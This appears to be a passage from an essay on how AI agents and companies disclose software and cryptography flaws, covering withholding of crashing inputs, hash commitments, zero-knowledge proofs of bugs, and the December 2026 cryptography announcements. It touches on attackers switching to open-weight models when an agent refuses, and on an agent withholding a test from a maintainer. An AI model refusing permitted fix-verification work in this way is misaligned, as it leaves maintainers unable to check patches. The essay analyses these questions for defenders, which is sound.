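The argument holds only if an attacker can learn something from the crashing input that the patch doesn't reveal. A public patch often reveals the flaw, which is the usual objection, but even the strongest model in Anthropic's Firefox tests couldn't trigger every flaw from its patch. The objection also doesn't apply before the patch is public.

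A second premise is that attackers can't easily get the same input elsewhere. Open-weight models weaken this premise, because an attacker can switch to one if a company's agent refuses to help. Willison quotes an Anthropic test on 100 hacking tasks in which the downloadable GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview.

That is a good objection to relying on refusals, but a weaker one to keeping a maintainer's file private. An attacker with GLM-5.3 still has to learn that the bug exists, find it, and spend time and money triggering it. Much of that work becomes easier once the patch is public, so this objection adds most to the first one then.

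Withholding a test also makes sense only if it lasts long enough for people to update. A few weeks may be enough for most users of a browser that updates itself, but would help hospitals much less. A US health official quoted by CyberScoop said hospitals take an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. Keeping every test secret for 491 days would be impractical, but a short delay can still protect the people who update during it.

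The evidence on patches counts heavily against the last premise, that the maintainer can manage without the crashing input. An unverified patch may break the program or leave the flaw open while users believe they are safe. A public patch that blocks only one route to the flaw is worse, because it shows attackers where to look and the flaw remains on updated machines. Refusing to give the maintainer the input could therefore help attackers.

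These objections give an agent little reason to withhold the input from a maintainer who has to check the fix, but some reason to withhold it from the public for a few weeks, especially if the flaw is serious and hard to trigger from the patch alone. The agent may not know whether the person asking is really the maintainer, a problem the companies' verification schemes are meant to solve.

### Limits on content, audience and timing

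"Withholding" can mean leaving something out, restricting who sees it, or publishing it later. Each has different costs.

A limit on **content** withholds part of the evidence from everyone. An agent might produce a record that crashes the badge program but not an exploit that takes over the computer. This does the maintainer little harm, because the crash is enough to test the length check. Leaving out the crashing record too would do much more harm.

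With a limit on **audience**, only selected people receive all the evidence, as when OpenAI sends a PoC privately to a maintainer. It is hard to decide who else needs it, and a very small audience can leave out the people who have to fix the flaw or protect others from it. Anthropic at first required partners in Project Glasswing to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 it let them share findings and code with maintainers, regulators and the public under responsible-disclosure standards, as Quartz (2026) reported.

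Delaying the release of evidence, as Anthropic does after a patch and Mozilla does with tests, still lets everyone see it eventually. The delay requires extra bookkeeping, but an agent could do much of it by preparing the test as a separate private change and scheduling a reminder for the maintainer to release it.

For a serious flaw in the badge program, the agent could combine all three by writing no exploit, sending the crashing record only to the maintainer, and preparing the full regression test for publication four weeks after the release. The patch could include the test that a 16-letter name still prints. If another company ships a modified copy of the program, the maintainer could send it the record early so its developers can check their own fix.

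## Proving that a bug exists without showing how to trigger it

The badge program's maintainer needs the crashing record, but many others only need to know that the flaw is real. Customers may want to prepare for an urgent update, and readers may doubt an AI company that says its model has found thousands of flaws that the company can't yet describe. To convince them, the finder can publish a fingerprint of the report now and the report itself later, prove mathematically that a triggering input exists, or show the evidence to someone the public trusts.

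### Fingerprints of unpublished reports

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. With a good one, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to find a second file with the same fingerprint. A finder can use one to make a **hash commitment**:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here *m* is the report, *r* is a long random number, ‖ means joining the two end to end, *H* is the hash function and *c* is the fingerprint. The finder publishes *c* straight away and keeps *m* and *r* private. When the finder later reveals them, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives *c*.

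Suppose the whole report on the badge program is the number 40, the length of the bad name, and the random number is 73. A toy hash function might square the combined number, 7340, and keep the middle four digits. The square is 53,875,600, so the finder publishes 8756 on 1 September. On 1 December, the finder reveals 73 and 40, and readers who do the sum get 8756 too. Without the random number, a reader could have tried every plausible length in September until one matched. (The toy function has only 10,000 possible fingerprints, so a cheat could easily find a different report that fits. A real one has far too many for that.)

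A match shows that the finder had the report by the day the fingerprint became public. It doesn't show that the report is true, since a false report has a fingerprint too. A company could also commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only the correct ones, so the number of commitments it never reveals matters too.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of commitments for flaws that its models find in open-source software. The models include an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced on 7 April. By 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries. An entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity and the discovery date once it has told the maintainer, but names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays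 in the list with a label, which makes it harder to hide bad guesses.

The dates are weaker evidence than they look because they come from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that a "date committed" can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider who wants proof of possession needs a copy of the page that a third party saved at the time.

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check whether the flaws are real by reproducing them. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009. A hash of any of the other 367 would have looked just as convincing as a hash of a confirmed one. But Anthropic had sent nearly two-thirds of its reports to maintainers without this check, and warns that these reports may include false alarms.

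### Proving that a secret input exists

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing the evidence for it. For example, you could prove to a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

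For a software flaw, the prover claims to know a secret input *w* for which

valid(P, w, T) = true and bad(P, w, T) = true.

*P* is a public program and *T* is a public limit on the number of steps. The first condition is that the run followed the program's instructions, and the second is that it broke a stated safety rule within *T* steps. In the badge program, the rule might forbid writing past the 16-byte slot, and *w* would be the record with the long name.

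*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes software that produces such proofs for programs written in C, C++ or Rust. The software translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary computer, then into a huge set of equations. The equations hold only if each step follows from the last and every read from memory returns what the program last wrote there. The prover fills in the values from a run that triggers the flaw. The prover's and verifier's computers then exchange messages until the verifier is sure, without seeing the values, that they satisfy the equations.

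The researchers also had to stop a prover from inventing a bug. A bad write might land in memory that the program is allowed to use, so Cheesecloth lets the prover choose a memory layout in which the error shows up. A dishonest prover could abuse this choice by making two pieces of memory overlap, so that correct code appeared faulty. Cheesecloth checks for such overlaps and rejects the run if it finds one.

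They tested it on three flaws that were already public, one each in GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance; FFmpeg, which handles video and audio; and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let strangers read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

| Program | Steps in the run | Multiplications to check | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
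| GRIT | 5,000 | 27 million | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 673 million | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 17 billion | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

An ordinary processor runs 1.3 million simple steps in about a thousandth of a second, but proving them took a day and a half on a machine with 128 processor cores. The OpenSSL run would have been 25 million steps long if the researchers hadn't removed the part that didn't depend on the secret input. Still, this was a big advance over earlier systems. According to Cuéllar and colleagues, Reverie had handled hacking-contest puzzles of up to 51,000 processor cycles, and Stack had been tried on code snippets of up to 50 lines.

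The proof hides the input that triggers the bug, but the claim being proved still reveals some information. The verifier has to know which program and version the claim covers, which safety rule the run broke, and roughly how long the run took. For FFmpeg, the public program was a module that calls the video decoder, which suggests where to look for the bug. The OpenSSL proof revealed that one user's password could reach another user, but not which kind of message caused it. Cuéllar and colleagues say researchers still need a formal way to measure these leaks.

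### Google's hidden quantum circuit

In March 2026, Google researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to hide part of an attack on elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, but the researchers estimated that an early one could break a key in as little as nine minutes. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the proof let others verify the result "without providing a roadmap for bad actors", and Google contacted the US government before publishing.

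The secret was a quantum circuit, a list of operations for one calculation that the attack depends on. Symbolic Software (2026) explains that the proof covers the circuit's size and its correct answers on 9,024 inputs that Google could not choose freely. This is strong evidence but not certainty, because a circuit that fails on one input in a thousand would still pass all 9,024 tests about one time in 8,000. However, the attack can tolerate rare errors.

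About two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a false proof that it had a circuit better than Google's on every measure. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that bugs in Google's checking code made it accept the proof. Google fixed the bugs, and its own claims were unaffected. But anyone who accepts a zero-knowledge proof still has to trust the code that checks it, and make sure that the claim says what they think it says. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) makes the same point about machine-checked mathematics, where human experts often still have to check the wording of a theorem even when its proof is valid.

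The secret lasted about two months. Gidney, who had found the hidden method at Google, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the French researcher André Schrottenloher used the team's earlier papers to work out similarly efficient circuits, which were slightly better on one measure. Gidney had expected this, and now thinks researchers should publish such results openly. Announcing a secret solution shows criminals and spies whom to threaten. It also attracts people to the problem and reveals that a solution exists, which can be the hardest part to establish.

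The earlier papers made this secret unusually easy to uncover, but Gidney's second point applies to software too. Someone searching a program for an unknown flaw may give up after a week, but someone who has seen a proof knows there is something to find. Two months of secrecy would be very useful for a software flaw, because a maintainer can often write and ship a patch in that time. It was much less useful to Google, because the attack won't be practical until somebody builds the computer.

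### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

By late November 2026, rumours were spreading online that AI companies had found ways to break common encryption. On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

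The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

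The British confirmation is useful because it comes from an agency with expert staff and a reputation to lose, but it isn't clear how independent it was. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse didn't describe any tests of its own. The agency also wants organisations to meet its existing deadlines for adopting post-quantum cryptography, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that those deadlines aren't optional. There is still little reason to doubt that the weaknesses are real, especially as two rival companies report finding them, but the public has to take their severity on trust.

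People guessed at the missing details. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes "increasingly dire speculation", including fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. A fuller statement on 2 December might have prevented some of this speculation without naming an algorithm. For example, the agencies could have said whether the discoveries broke anything completely or only made it somewhat weaker than expected.

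The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of academic cryptographers, had examined some of Anthropic's other results in November. The panel is independent of Anthropic and includes Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins (Wheatley, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability*, 2026). Several members received the company's work on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, on 16 November. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needed vastly more computation than earlier attacks on those standards, which were already far beyond practical reach.

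Anthropic also published the lattice papers, so other cryptographers can check whether CIRG is right, but they can't do that with the December findings. A panel like CIRG could still examine secret results and say publicly who examined them, what they reproduced and what they couldn't check. However, every extra examiner could leak the details, a risk Microsoft knows from sharing its own vulnerability details with security companies.

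### What the maintainer still has to learn

None of these methods shows the badge program's maintainer which line to repair. A commitment gives the maintainer no usable information until the finder opens it. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the program can write past the slot, but the maintainer would still have to find the flaw. The proof would at least filter out false reports, such as those that overwhelmed cURL, but the maintainer can do that in seconds by running the program on a file that crashes it.

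Such a proof makes more sense when the finder and the maintainer are in dispute. Cuéllar and colleagues had in mind vendors who ignore a private report while their users remain exposed. The finder could then pressure the vendor by publishing a proof without revealing the input that triggers the bug. But users would learn only that they were in danger, so they couldn't block the attack or switch off the faulty part, as administrators could after the full disclosure of Dirty Frag. Trail of Bits similarly argues that although proofs can show that a patch is important, defenders eventually need the details.

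The cryptographic findings are easier to keep secret from the people who have to act on them, because a bank can replace an old algorithm without understanding its weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. But if the findings stay secret, an organisation that can't replace everything at once doesn't know what to replace first.

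Any public proof about a named program also gives attackers a hint. Madhavapeddy's agent had only a hint about where to look when it exploited cohttp in under a minute. Anthropic's ledger largely avoids this problem by leaving out the project's name. A zero-knowledge proof normally can't leave out the name, although Stack's method can show that one of several pieces of code is vulnerable without revealing which. If someone extended it to whole programs, a finder could prove that one of 50 popular libraries had a serious flaw. Attackers would have much less information, but users wouldn't know which library to update.

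The December announcements named no algorithm, but every other capable laboratory could learn from them that looking for weaknesses in current cryptography was worth the effort. The companies had little chance of keeping that quiet, since rumours were already circulating and the NSA needed a reason to hurry people along. But they could have made their claims easier to check later by including a hash commitment for each finding in the joint statement, which contains none. The commitments would have revealed almost nothing, and once the details came out, cryptographers could have used them to confirm that these were the weaknesses the companies had in December.
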